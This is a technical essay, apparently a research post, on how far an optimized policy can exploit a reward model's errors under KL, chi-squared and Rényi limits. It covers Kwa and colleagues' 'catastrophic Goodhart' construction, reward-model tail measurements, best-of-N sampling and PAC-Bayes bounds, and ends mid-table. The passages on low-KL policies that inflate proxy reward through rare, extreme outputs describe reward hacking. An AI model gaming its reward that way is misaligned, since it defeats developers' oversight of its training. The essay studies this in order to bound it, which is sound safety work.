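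A softened cap connects this case with the cap on the density ratio. It requires that for every set of outputs,

probability under π ≤ γ · (probability under π0) + τ.

With τ = 0, this condition strictly caps the density ratio at γ, and with γ = 1 it limits total variation to τ. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) shows that the condition is equivalent to a limit on a single divergence. Under this condition, if X lies between 0 and B, its mean under π is at most γ times its mean under π0, plus τB. The bound therefore still holds when a policy exceeds the cap on a small share of its outputs, as long as the errors have a known maximum.

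### Choosing the best order

If several moments are finite, the designer can compute a bound from each and use the lowest. For normal errors, the KL bound is exact. Suppose X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ under π0, and π shifts its distribution up by λσ. The exploited error is then λσ and KL is λ²/2, so the KL bound σ√(2·KL) also equals λσ.

Van Erven and Harremoës give the Rényi divergence between two such normal distributions as D_p = pλ²/2. The exponent in the Rényi form is then

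((p − 1)/p) · pλ²/2 = (p − 1)λ²/2 = λ²/(2(q − 1)),

where the last step uses p − 1 = 1/(q − 1). So the divergence factor is exp(λ²/(2(q − 1))), which falls quickly as q rises. The other factor, the q-th root of the moment of order q, rises slowly, roughly as σ√(q/e). For λ = 4, which is 8 nats of KL, the limits are as follows.

| q | Divergence factor | q-th root of the moment | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
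| 2 | 2,981 | 1.00σ | 2,981σ |
| 4 | 14.4 | 1.32σ | 18.9σ |
| 8 | 3.14 | 1.79σ | 5.6σ |
| 16 | 1.70 | 2.48σ | 4.2σ |
| 32 | 1.29 | 3.47σ | 4.5σ |

The exploited error is 4σ. The second moment gives a limit that is far too high, while the sixteenth gives one only about 5% too high. In general, choosing q near λ² makes the divergence factor about √e and the moment factor about λσ/√e. Their product is about λσ, or σ√(2·KL), so the bound again grows like the square root of KL. This argument doesn't require exactly normal errors. Ohnishi and Honorio's bound on the moments of any sub-Gaussian error also grows like √q.

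A limit on the Rényi divergence at one order also limits it at every lower order. A limit on χ² is a limit on D₂, so it gives a bound for any q of 2 or more. In the previous section, with a χ² of 100, the variance bound allowed an exploited error of 10σ, while the KL bound for normal errors allowed about 3σ. If the designer knows that the error's tenth moment is no larger than a normal distribution's, the Rényi form gives 3.15σ for the same χ².

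The same trick works for some heavy-tailed errors. A KL limit does not bound the mean of the lognormal error from the first section, but the q-th root of that error's moment of order q is exp(q/2), which is finite for every q. If the designer limits D₂ to 8 nats, the mean error under π is at most exp(8/q + q/2) for every q ≥ 2. This bound is 148 at q = 2 and reaches its minimum of 55 at q = 4, which is still poor compared with the mean error of 1.65 under π0.

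High moments are also even harder to estimate from a sample than σ is, because the largest few errors dominate them.

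## A power-law error that defeats a KL limit but not a chi-squared limit

To defeat a KL limit under heavy-tailed error, Kwa and colleagues choose a large threshold t and a smaller number c. They multiply the probabilities of all outputs with errors above t by a common factor, chosen so that these probabilities add up to c/t, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total stays 1. Apart from the outputs with errors above t, the new policy behaves almost exactly like π0. Those outputs contribute at least c/t times t, or c, to the mean error.

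The cost of this change in KL is at most

(c/t) · log(1 / P(X > t)),

where P(X > t) is the chance under π0 that the error exceeds t. If the tail is exponential, with P(X > t) = exp(−t), the logarithm equals t and the cost is about c nats for any large threshold. For a heavy-tailed error the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t rises. That is essentially the whole proof of their Theorem 1: for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as large as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like. Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities, whose means can hardly move when KL is close to zero, as the KL bound in the first section implies.

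Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time rather than choosing an error directly, but each token is just appended to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. So we can reweight the finished texts as above and give each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. This reproduces the reweighted distribution exactly. The KL divergence is no larger than in the original construction, because all texts on the same side of the threshold had their probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

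Together, these theorems imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL close to zero. Because their KL is so low, their true reward is no better than that of π0. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

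### The calculation for a power law

Let P(X > t) = t^(−a) for t above 1, with a greater than 1 so that the mean is finite. The construction multiplies the probability of each output above the threshold by w = c·t^(a−1). For large t this gives

- KL ≈ (c/t) · log(c·t^(a−1)),
- χ² ≈ c²·t^(a−2),
- exploited error ≈ c·a/(a − 1).

KL tends to zero for every a, but χ² grows without limit when a exceeds 2, which is also the condition for the error to have finite variance. The values below are for a = 3, the power-law error from the first section, which has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87.

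| Threshold t | c | How often π exceeds t | KL (nats) | χ² | Exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 14.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 million | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 trillion | 1,500 |

In the second row, the error exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs under π0 and once in a thousand under π, so w is a billion. The logarithm of a billion is 20.7, and multiplying it by one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. The errors above the threshold average 15,000, so they raise the mean error by 15. If the error had been normal with the same standard deviation, 0.02 nats would have allowed a rise of only 0.17. The policy would also be hard to catch by reading its outputs, because someone who read a hundred of them would see no error above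 10,000 about nine times in ten.

The variance bound holds for this policy but is very loose, since with χ² at a million it allows an exploited error of 870. It is more informative about how large χ² must be to reach a given exploited error. Any policy with an exploited error of 15 must have a χ² of at least 300. A designer who caps χ² at 100 therefore rules out every policy in the table and limits the exploited error to 8.7.

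χ² grows much faster than KL as the bad outputs get worse. Suppose the policy in the second row still produced bad outputs one time in a thousand, but their errors were ten times larger, above 100,000. The exploited error would rise from 15 to 150. KL would rise only from 0.020 to 0.027 nats, because it depends on the logarithm of w, while χ² would rise from a million to a billion.

### Other orders fail when their moment is infinite

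The same calculation works for a Rényi divergence of any order p above 1. The outputs above the threshold contribute

c^p · t^((p−1)a − p)

to the average of w^p, and the remaining outputs contribute almost exactly 1. The power of t is positive when a is greater than p/(p − 1), which is the q that Hölder's inequality pairs with p. If a is smaller than q, the contribution vanishes as t rises, and so does the divergence. A power-law error has a finite moment of order q only when a is greater than q. So the limit on the policy stops working at exactly the point where the bound from Hölder's inequality loses its moment.

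For a = 3 and c = 10, the exploited error is about 15 at each of these thresholds, and the divergences in nats are as follows.

| Order p | Matching q | Moment of order q | t = 10⁴ | t = 10⁶ | t = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | none | – | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.000004 |
| 1.25 | 5 | infinite | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2 | finite | 13.8 | 18.4 | 23.0 |
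| ∞ | 1 | finite | 20.7 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Order 1.5 is the borderline case. A cap of 5 nats would exclude these policies, but not all the others. We could instead raise each density ratio by an amount proportional to the squared error, up to some large maximum. For any fixed exploited error, the divergence then falls very slowly to zero as the maximum rises.

A χ² limit fails in the same way if the error has infinite variance. With a = 1.5, c = 10 and t = 10⁸, χ² is only 0.01, but the mean error rises by 30. Heavy tails of the form exp(−x^θ), with θ below 1, don't cause this failure because all their moments are finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives Rényi guarantees for them.

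### The tails of real reward models

Researchers can measure the tail of a proxy reward much more easily than the tail of its error. For tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics problems, they can use the proxy's tail to tell whether the error is heavy-tailed, because the true reward has a small range. In general, heavy tails in the true reward and the error could cancel and leave a light-tailed proxy, but Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

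In one experiment, two reward models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens each. The scores from the smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked normally distributed. Those from Starling 7B-alpha were harder to interpret, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. The Hill estimator uses the largest values in a sample to estimate 1/a, where a is the tail exponent of a power law. For Starling's scores, the estimate was near 0.2 in part of its range. If that reflected a real power law, a would be about 5 and the variance would be finite, so a χ² limit would still work. But random tokens are a poor stand-in for the outputs of a reference policy. The 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat are a better one, and the Hill estimate for those never settled on a value, though it should for a power law.

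Random sampling can't reach very rare outputs, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm designed to attack language models. The strings it found were not worth exploiting. Llama would produce the best one with a probability of about e^(−1340), so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. For the same KL, a policy could sample only from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

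Later measurements cover newer models and larger samples per prompt:

- In their work on best-of-N sampling, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to about 20,000 answers to one school mathematics problem. For the best of the four, ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one. They did not estimate how fast the tails thin out.
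- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial solutions to a competition problem and scored 5,000 completions of each with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tails closely matched a normal distribution.
- Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models and fitted nine families of distributions to one set of problems. For wrong answers scored by the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test 20% of the time, a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails, 21%, and a skewed normal distribution 55%. So the scores often weren't normal, but allowing for skew helped far more than allowing for heavy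 tails.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Its Hill estimates from these scaled rewards, computed for 500 prompts, range from light to heavy tails. This looks like an exception, but it has no bearing on whether the moment-generating function is finite.

Light tails make the KL bound valid, but optimizing the proxy can still favor wrong answers. In 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and dataset that Yano and colleagues tabulate, wrong answers had a lower mean score than right ones but a larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of many sampled scores depends mostly on the variance, so best-of-N sampling starts picking wrong answers as N grows. For one reward model on school mathematics, their approximate formula predicts that this starts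 at only about 20 samples.

This evidence does not go far enough down the tail to rule out the construction. A sample of 10,000 responses gives little information about responses rarer than one in 10,000, and the policy in the second row of the first table relied on responses that π0 produces one time in a trillion. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for best-of-N sampling, where a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until N approaches 1/δ. In one of the paper's simulations, the error followed a Student t distribution whose tail is a power law with a = 30. In theory, the true reward must eventually fall back to its average under π0, but it was still rising at N = 512. The paper also tests 65 combinations of task and reward model on real data, with 32 responses per prompt, and finds few failures in the tail, all in code generation.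 I read this as decent evidence about small N but almost none about heavy tails in the strict sense.

### Whether the counterexample matters in practice

The theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the policy has already sampled, and nobody samples a trillion outputs to find one extreme score. If one did turn up, a score of 10,000 among scores of about 1.5 would be obvious in the training logs. Kwa and colleagues note that low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. When the objective is proxy reward minus a multiple of KL, they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL will both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too.

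This reply is weaker when training can reach large errors gradually. In one run, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial error that grew with the number of times a response used the word "the", and training drove the proxy reward above a billion. They also expect trouble when the developer holds KL at a fixed target. Suppose the policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, the frequency of bad ones and the severity of the bad ones. Increasing severity adds very little KL, so the policy gets the most proxy reward at a fixed KL by making bad responses more severe and offsetting the added KL with lower frequency or quality. Once the errors are large, lowering quality reduces proxy reward much less than lowering frequency does.

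A more practical answer is to cap the proxy. If the true reward is never negative and the developer clips the proxy at 100, no error can exceed 100. For the power law with a = 3, the cap changes the scores of only about one in a million outputs from π0, yet it limits the construction to raising the mean error by about 0.3 at 0.02 nats of KL. Atari researchers have long clipped changes in game score to between −1 and 1.

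Clipping gives every output above the cap the same reward, so the policy isn't trained to distinguish between them. This doesn't matter if scores that high are always mistakes, but Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Squashing the scores smoothly, for instance with a sigmoid function, doesn't help best-of-N sampling. Gui and colleagues point out that this method uses only the ranking of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which outputs it chooses or their true reward.

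A language model's errors always have a maximum, so a KL limit does bound the exploited error, but the bound can be very large. Suppose the power-law error with a = 3 has a maximum of a million instead of 100. At 0.02 nats, the construction can raise the mean error by about 600, roughly 2,000 times as much as with a maximum of 100. The standard deviation stays at about 0.87, because errors that large are too rare to affect it much. A χ² limit of 0.04, which is about equally strict for small changes of policy, therefore keeps the exploited error to about 0.17 with either maximum. With a = 1.5, the maximum does affect the variance bound, because σ grows roughly with the fourth root of the maximum and is about 63 when the maximum is a million.

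## How much optimization a chi-squared budget allows

A chi-squared limit protects against errors that a KL limit misses, but it also stops optimization much sooner. Suppose a designer will tolerate an exploited error of up to 3σ. If they know only that the error has a finite variance σ², the bound σ√χ² requires a χ² of at most 9. If they also know that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the bound σ√(2·KL) allows a KL of up to 4.5 nats. KL is never more than log(1 + χ²), so limiting χ² to 9 keeps KL below about 2.3 nats, roughly half of what the sub-Gaussian bound allows. For a tolerance of 5σ, the limits are a χ² of 25 or a KL of 12.5 nats, and the χ² limit keeps KL below about 3.3 nats, roughly a quarter of the KL limit. The amount of useful optimization lost depends on how the designer optimizes.

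### Best-of-N sampling

Let u be the fraction of π0's outputs that have a lower proxy reward than a given output. If every single output is improbable and none tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under π0. The best of N samples has a rank below u only if all N samples do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density ratio:

w = N·u^(N−1).

Best-of-19 therefore makes the very best outputs 19 times as likely and a median output about 14,000 times less likely. Both divergences follow from this ratio.

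- **Chi-squared.** The average of w² under π0 is N²/(2N − 1). Subtracting 1 gives χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).
- **KL.** The log of w is log N + (N − 1)·log u. For the winning sample, u^N is uniform between 0 and 1, and the log of a uniform number averages −1, so log u averages −1/N. Hence KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Mroueh reaches the same formulas by comparing one exponentially distributed variable with the largest of N.

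*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which many papers have quoted as an exact identity, is only an upper bound. If π0 has two equally likely outputs, KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the three-response example, best-of-4 has a KL of 0.52 nats and a χ² of 1.13, while the formulas give 0.64 and 1.29. The formulas are safe to use because they overstate the divergences, and for long responses they overstate them very little. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.12 nats when N = 243 and δ is one in a million.

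A budget of 3σ allows N = 19 samples under the variance bound and 243 under the KL bound. A budget of 5σ allows 51 and about 730,000, respectively. The gap widens because the variance bound grows roughly as √(N/2) and the KL bound only as √(2·log N).

### The same bound in 1954

For best-of-N, the variance bound limits the exploited error to at most σ(N − 1)/√(2N − 1). Statisticians derived this expression in 1954 to find how large the highest of N independent measurements could be on average, given only the standard deviation. Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, extended earlier results for symmetric distributions by Plackett and Moriguti. Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, used the calculus of variations. Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi (2020), in *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of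 order statistics*, state that the expected maximum is at most μ + σ(N − 1)/√(2N − 1), where μ is the mean.

Best-of-N selects one of the N samples, so the selected output's error can't be larger than the largest error among them. The exploited error is therefore at most the expected maximum of the N errors. This bound doesn't require a divergence, and it holds whether or not outputs tie. The two quantities are equal when the proxy ranks outputs in the order of their errors, for example when all outputs have the same true reward.

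Some error distribution also attains the 1954 bound. Equality in the variance bound requires the error to increase linearly with w, so the error must be proportional to u^(N−1), apart from an additive constant. For N = 2 this is a uniform distribution. This agrees with a result for samples of two. *Equivalence of Hartley–David–Gumbel and Papathanasiou bounds and some further remarks* (Balakrishnan and Balasubramanian, 1993) shows that the 1954 bound is then equivalent to another bound that characterizes the uniform distribution. For N = 19, the worst-case error is bounded, so it has no heavy tail. More than half of the outputs have almost exactly the smallest error, and the largest error is 6.1σ above the mean.

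A different error distribution attains the bound at each N, so the table also compares the bounds with results for particular distributions. The rows marked "exact" use the expected maximum, which assumes that the proxy ranks outputs by their errors.

| What the designer knows about the error | Largest N for 3σ | Largest N for 5σ |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance (variance bound) | 19 | 51 |
| Finite variance and symmetric about its mean | 35 | 99 |
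| Power law with a = 3 (exact) | 27 | 79 |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale σ (KL bound) | 243 | about 730,000 |
| Normal (exact) | about 440 | about 2 million |

Balakrishnan and colleagues also give a smaller bound for symmetric distributions, which the second row uses. Symmetry nearly doubles the allowance, but it is still far below the allowance for a sub-Gaussian error.

I find the power-law row the most informative. If the error has a power-law tail, the variance bound is only somewhat stricter than necessary, allowing 19 and 51 samples when the true limits are 27 and 79. If the designer wrongly assumed a sub-Gaussian error and drew 243 samples, the policy could exploit 8σ of error instead of 3σ. With 730,000 samples, it could exploit 139σ instead of 5σ. The variance bound is much too strict mainly when the error is light-tailed but the designer can't prove it.

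Reducing N also lowers the score by a smaller fraction than it lowers the number of samples. If the proxy reward is normal under π0, best-of-243 raises it by 2.81 standard deviations on average and best-of-19 by 1.84, so the designer keeps about two thirds of the gain with a thirteenth of the samples. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a single sample from π0 on the proxy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 95% for 19 samples and 99.6% for 243. A smaller N may help the true reward, since Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model can get worse when N is large. At the 5σ tolerance the designer keeps less than half of the proxy gain, since 51 samples raise the proxy by 2.26 standard deviations and 730,000 raise it by 4.80.

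### A normal score shifted upwards

Training with a KL penalty changes the policy differently. If the proxy reward is normal under π0 with standard deviation s, then under the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus β times KL, it is still normal with the same standard deviation, but its mean is higher by s²/β. This is a shift of λ = s/β standard deviations, so halving β doubles the shift.

For such a shift, KL is λ²/2 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is λ², as in the section on other moments. This Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so χ² = exp(λ²) − 1. In the worst case for the designer, the shifted score is the error itself, and the bounds compare with the true shift as follows.

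| λ | KL (nats) | χ² | True shift | KL bound | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1σ | 1σ | 1.31σ |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 2σ | 2σ | 7.3σ |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,102 | 3σ | 3σ | 90σ |

The variance bound is fine at λ = 1 but useless at λ = 3. A χ² budget of 9 permits a shift of only 1.5σ, and nearly tripling the budget to 25 raises that to 1.8σ.

Very rare outputs account for the huge χ². At λ = 3, half of the average of w² comes from outputs whose scores are more than 6σ above the old mean. The reference policy produces these about once in a billion times and the optimized policy about once in 740. Enormous errors on these outputs would matter a great deal, and the variance bound has to allow for them because it depends on the errors only through σ.

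Best-of-243 has the same KL of 4.5 nats as the shift with λ = 3, but its χ² is 121 instead of 8,102 because it makes no output more than 243 times as likely. It raises a normal score by 2.81σ instead of 3σ. On a normal score, best-of-N comes close to the largest gain that a χ² budget allows. At the χ² of best-of-19, which is 8.76, the largest possible gain is 1.86σ, and the policy that achieves it has the clipped straight-line density ratio from the section on the variance bound. Best-of-19 gains 1.84σ, and the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces gains 1.51σ. A developer who must meet a χ² limit therefore loses some of the available gain by training with a KL penalty.

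### Long outputs

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its density ratio is also a product, with one factor per step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and KL adds up over the steps. The average of w² behaves differently. If the steps are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so 1 + χ² multiplies:

1 + χ² of the whole output = (1 + χ² of step 1) × (1 + χ² of step 2) × …

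Suppose a text has 100 places where π0 chooses between two equally likely words, and training makes the policy choose one of them about 66% of the time. Each choice has a χ² of 0.1 and a KL of 0.051 nats. Over the whole text, KL is 5.1 nats, but χ² is 1.1^100 − 1, or about 13,780. The variance bound therefore allows an exploited error of 117σ after what looks like a fairly gentle change of style.

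To keep the χ² of a whole 100-step text at 9, the designer would have to hold each step to 0.023, which moves the choice from 50% to only about 58%. With 1,000 such choices, the limit is 0.0023 per step, or about 52%. Real tokens depend on the ones before them, but if every step has a χ² of at least 0.1 whatever came before it, the total after 100 steps is still at least as large as it would be with independent steps of 0.1 each.

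The designer can get a much tighter bound if the error is known to be a sum of independent contributions from the steps. Suppose the reward model overrates a text in proportion to how many of the favoured words it contains. The variance bound then applies to each step separately and limits the rise in that step's average error to √0.1, or 0.316, of its standard deviation. Over one hundred steps, the rises add up to at most 31.6 times the standard deviation of one step. The standard deviation of the whole error, σ, is ten times that of one step, so the limit is 3.16σ. The exact exploited error is also 3.16σ, and the KL bound gives 3.19σ. The 117σ bound is necessary only for errors that depend on how the choices combine.

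When prompts are scored separately, by contrast, the variance bound uses the average χ² rather than a product, so a policy with a χ² of 0.1 on each of 100 prompts still counts as 0.1. Huang and colleagues' paper on preference training defines the coverage coefficient as this kind of average, over both prompts and responses. The average can hide a large change on one prompt, since a χ² of 10 on one prompt and 0 on the other 99 also averages 0.1. The mean error on that one prompt could rise by 3.2 times the error's standard deviation there. Huang and colleagues' paper on best-of-N sampling avoids this problem by defining the coefficient for a single prompt. An agent that takes 100 actions before receiving one score is like the long text, so its χ² multiplies.

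### The budget also limits useful gains

The proof of the variance bound works for any quantity, including the true reward, so the true reward can rise by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under π0. In the three-response example that standard deviation is 1.2, so a policy with a χ² of 1.05 can't improve the true reward by more than 1.23, even with a perfect reward model. Always giving the best response improves it by 1.6 but requires a χ² of 2.33.

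The same rule limits the proxy gain, so the designer can check before training whether the variance bound could ever guarantee an improvement. A guarantee is possible only if the error has a smaller standard deviation under π0 than the proxy reward. In the example, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.19, so the proxy gain is at most 1.19√χ². The limit on exploited error is 1.95√χ², which is larger at every χ², so the variance bound cannot guarantee an improvement at any budget.

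The cap limits useful gains most when π0 rarely succeeds. Let the true reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the success rate under π0. Then the success rate under π is at most p + √(χ²·p(1 − p)). The table compares this ceiling with the KL ceiling, using the two budgets for an exploited error of 3σ.

| Success rate under π0 | Highest possible rate with χ² = 9 | Highest possible rate with KL = 4.5 nats |
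|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

Kwa has commented that a chi-squared limit is quite restrictive in practice and will probably be useful only when the reference policy is already capable. He argues that the limit prevents the new policy from becoming exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any particular state. The table supports his view. With a χ² of 9, a policy can make a one-in-a-million success about 3,000 times as likely, but it will still fail 99.7% of the time.

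A "capable" reference policy can still fail most of the time, though. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, a χ² of 9 is enough to take it to certain success, provided the proxy can identify the right answers. Many uses of best-of-N sampling are like this. The requirement is much stricter for long tasks. If a task has 100 independent steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, a π0 that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, and a χ² of 1.7 is enough to reach certain success. At 95% per step, π0 completes the task 0.6% of the time and would need a χ² of 168. At 90%, it would need about 37,600. With a budget of 9, the policy that starts at 95% per step can complete the task at most 24% of the time.

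## Learning guarantees from finite variance: the PAC-Bayes version

Learning theorists use the same inequality for a different proxy. A *predictor*, such as a neural network with particular weights, has a *loss* on each example, which is higher for worse predictions. Its true loss is the average over all the examples it might be given. Nobody can compute that, so the learner uses the measured loss, which is the average over n examples. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (Holland, 2019) calls this the "canonical proxy". A learner who searches many predictors for a low measured loss tends to find some that did well on those examples by chance.

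PAC-Bayes theory limits this luck. The learner fixes a *prior*, a probability distribution over predictors, before seeing any data. After seeing the data, the learner chooses another distribution, the *posterior*, and draws a predictor from it. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct": with high probability over the random choice of examples, the true loss under the posterior exceeds the measured loss by only a small amount. The guarantee covers every posterior at once, so it holds however hard the learner searched. The prior is a fixed reference for measuring how far the search moved the posterior, and it doesn't have to express a belief.

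| Proxy optimization | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|
| Output | Predictor |
| Reference policy | Prior |
| Optimized policy | Posterior |
| Proxy reward | Minus the measured loss |
| True reward | Minus the true loss |
| Proxy error X | True loss minus measured loss |

The learner has a big advantage over the designer of a reward model because the learner's error comes only from sampling. For any fixed predictor, this error averages zero over the possible data sets, and its variance is the variance of the loss on one example divided by n, so more data make the error smaller.

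### The finite-variance bound

Let κ be the variance of the loss on one example, averaged over the prior. The proof has three steps.

1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, in the uncentred form given earlier, the mean error under the posterior is at most √((1 + χ²) · S), where S is the mean of X² under the prior.
2. S depends on the data but not on the posterior. Over all the data sets that the learner might have drawn, its average is κ/n.
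3. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε, S is at most κ/(nε).

Together these give, for every posterior at once,

true loss − measured loss ≤ √(κ(1 + χ²)/(nε)).

Only step 3 is probabilistic, and it doesn't involve the posterior, so the learner can choose the posterior after looking at the data. The uncentred form is the right one here because the learner wants to bound the gap itself, and there is a gap even if the posterior equals the prior. For exploited error, that form was needlessly loose.

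Honorio and Jaakkola (2014), in *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers*, proved a bound of this kind for linear classifiers. They considered KL the natural divergence for sub-Gaussian data and χ² the natural one for general data. Bégin and colleagues then used the same scheme with Rényi divergences, for bounded losses. Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, removed the restriction to bounded losses. They replaced Cauchy–Schwarz with Hölder's inequality, which gives

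gap ≤ (average of w^p under the prior)^(1/p) · (M/ε)^(1/q),

where M is the moment of order q of the sampling error, averaged over data sets and over the prior. The case p = q = 2 is the finite-variance bound.

Their proof also works for dependent examples, as long as M is small. For time series whose distant values are nearly independent, they get a bound of the same form if the data have a finite sixth moment.

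Alquier and Guedj also derive the posterior that minimizes the bound. At p = 2, its density ratio to the prior falls linearly as the measured loss rises, and is zero above a cutoff. The policy that is worst for the designer has the same form, because each maximizes the increase in some score for a given χ².

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a learner has 100 predictors, gives each a prior probability of 1%, and picks the one with the lowest measured loss. The density ratio for that predictor is 100 and for the others it is zero, so χ² is 99 and KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats. With κ = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the limit is

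√(1 × 100 / (10,000 × 0.05)) = √0.2, or about 0.45.

For comparison, take a loss with a range of 2, whose variance can't exceed 1. The KL bound that Alquier proves first says that for any λ fixed before seeing the data, and a loss with range R,

gap ≤ λR²/(8n) + (KL + log(1/ε))/λ.

Any choice of a single predictor has the same KL here, so the learner can set λ in advance to its best value, about 390, which gives a limit of 0.039. To get the same limit from the finite-variance bound, the learner would need about 1.3 million examples instead of 10,000.

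Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, identify two factors behind this difference. The finite-variance bound depends on 1/ε, which is 20 here, and on 1 + χ², which is 100, and it multiplies them to get 2,000. The KL bound depends on log(1/ε), which is about 3, and its counterpart to 1 + χ² is 4.6. It adds these to get 7.6. For a failure probability of one in a million, the finite-variance limit becomes 100 and the KL limit becomes 0.061.

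With a plain average, a better proof could not remove these penalties. Suppose the predictors are 100 trading strategies, with loss equal to minus the profit. Each strategy earns 4,000 on one trade in 16 million, a different trade for each strategy, and nothing on the rest. The variance is 1 and the true average profit is 0.00025 per trade. In about 6% of samples of 10,000 trades, one of the strategies has a win, so it appears to earn 0.40 per trade and the learner picks it. For a 6% risk of failure, the finite-variance bound is 0.41, which is almost exact. The KL bound still holds, but it rises to 78 because the range of the profits is now 4,000 instead of 2.

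The same example contradicts two sharper bounds that Ohnishi and Honorio give for losses with finite variance, one of which replaces 1 + χ² with its square root. At ε = 0.05 the bounds would limit the gap to 0.14 and 0.16, but the gap is 0.40 in 6% of samples, more than the 5% they allow. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for each predictor with 95% probability, but averages over the prior as if it held for all predictors at once. In the example, each strategy scores well by chance in a different set of samples, so the probabilities of failure add up. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues repeat both bounds in their comparison. The older bound with 1 + χ² is unaffected.

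A learner who knows more about the tails of the losses can reduce the effect of the factors of 100 and 1/ε without switching to KL. If the losses are sub-Gaussian with scale 1, Alquier and Guedj's bound can be used with any q of 2 or more, and both factors enter only through their q-th roots. The best choice here is q ≈ 17, which gives a limit of 0.067.

### Changing the average

Holland keeps the logarithms under weak moment assumptions by changing how the learner measures the loss. Instead of averaging the losses themselves, the learner averages s·ψ(loss/s), where s is a scale and ψ is a soft truncation:

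- ψ(u) = u − u³/6 when u is between −√2 and √2,
- ψ(u) = 2√2/3, or about 0.94, when u is larger, and minus that when u is smaller.

Losses much smaller than s hardly change, and no single loss can count for more than 0.94s. The method works because ψ(u) is never larger than log(1 + u + u²/2). The average of exp(ψ(loss/s)) is therefore at most

1 + (mean loss)/s + (mean squared loss)/(2s²).

So a finite second moment is enough to control the exponential average in the KL argument.

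For a list of predictors, Holland's Theorem 7 says that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true loss of every predictor h exceeds its truncated average by at most

√(2m(log(1/prior probability of h) + log(1/δ))/n),

where m is the mean squared loss of h. (Holland computes s from δ alone, but the proof requires δ times the prior probability.) With 100 predictors, m = 1 and a 5% risk of failure, the limit is 0.041 and s is about 25. A win of 4,000 then counts as only 23, and adds 0.0023 to a strategy's average instead of 0.40.

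The table gives the limits for choosing one of 100 predictors on 10,000 examples.

| Assumption about the loss | Average | Limit at ε = 0.05 | Limit at ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | Plain | 0.45 | 100 |
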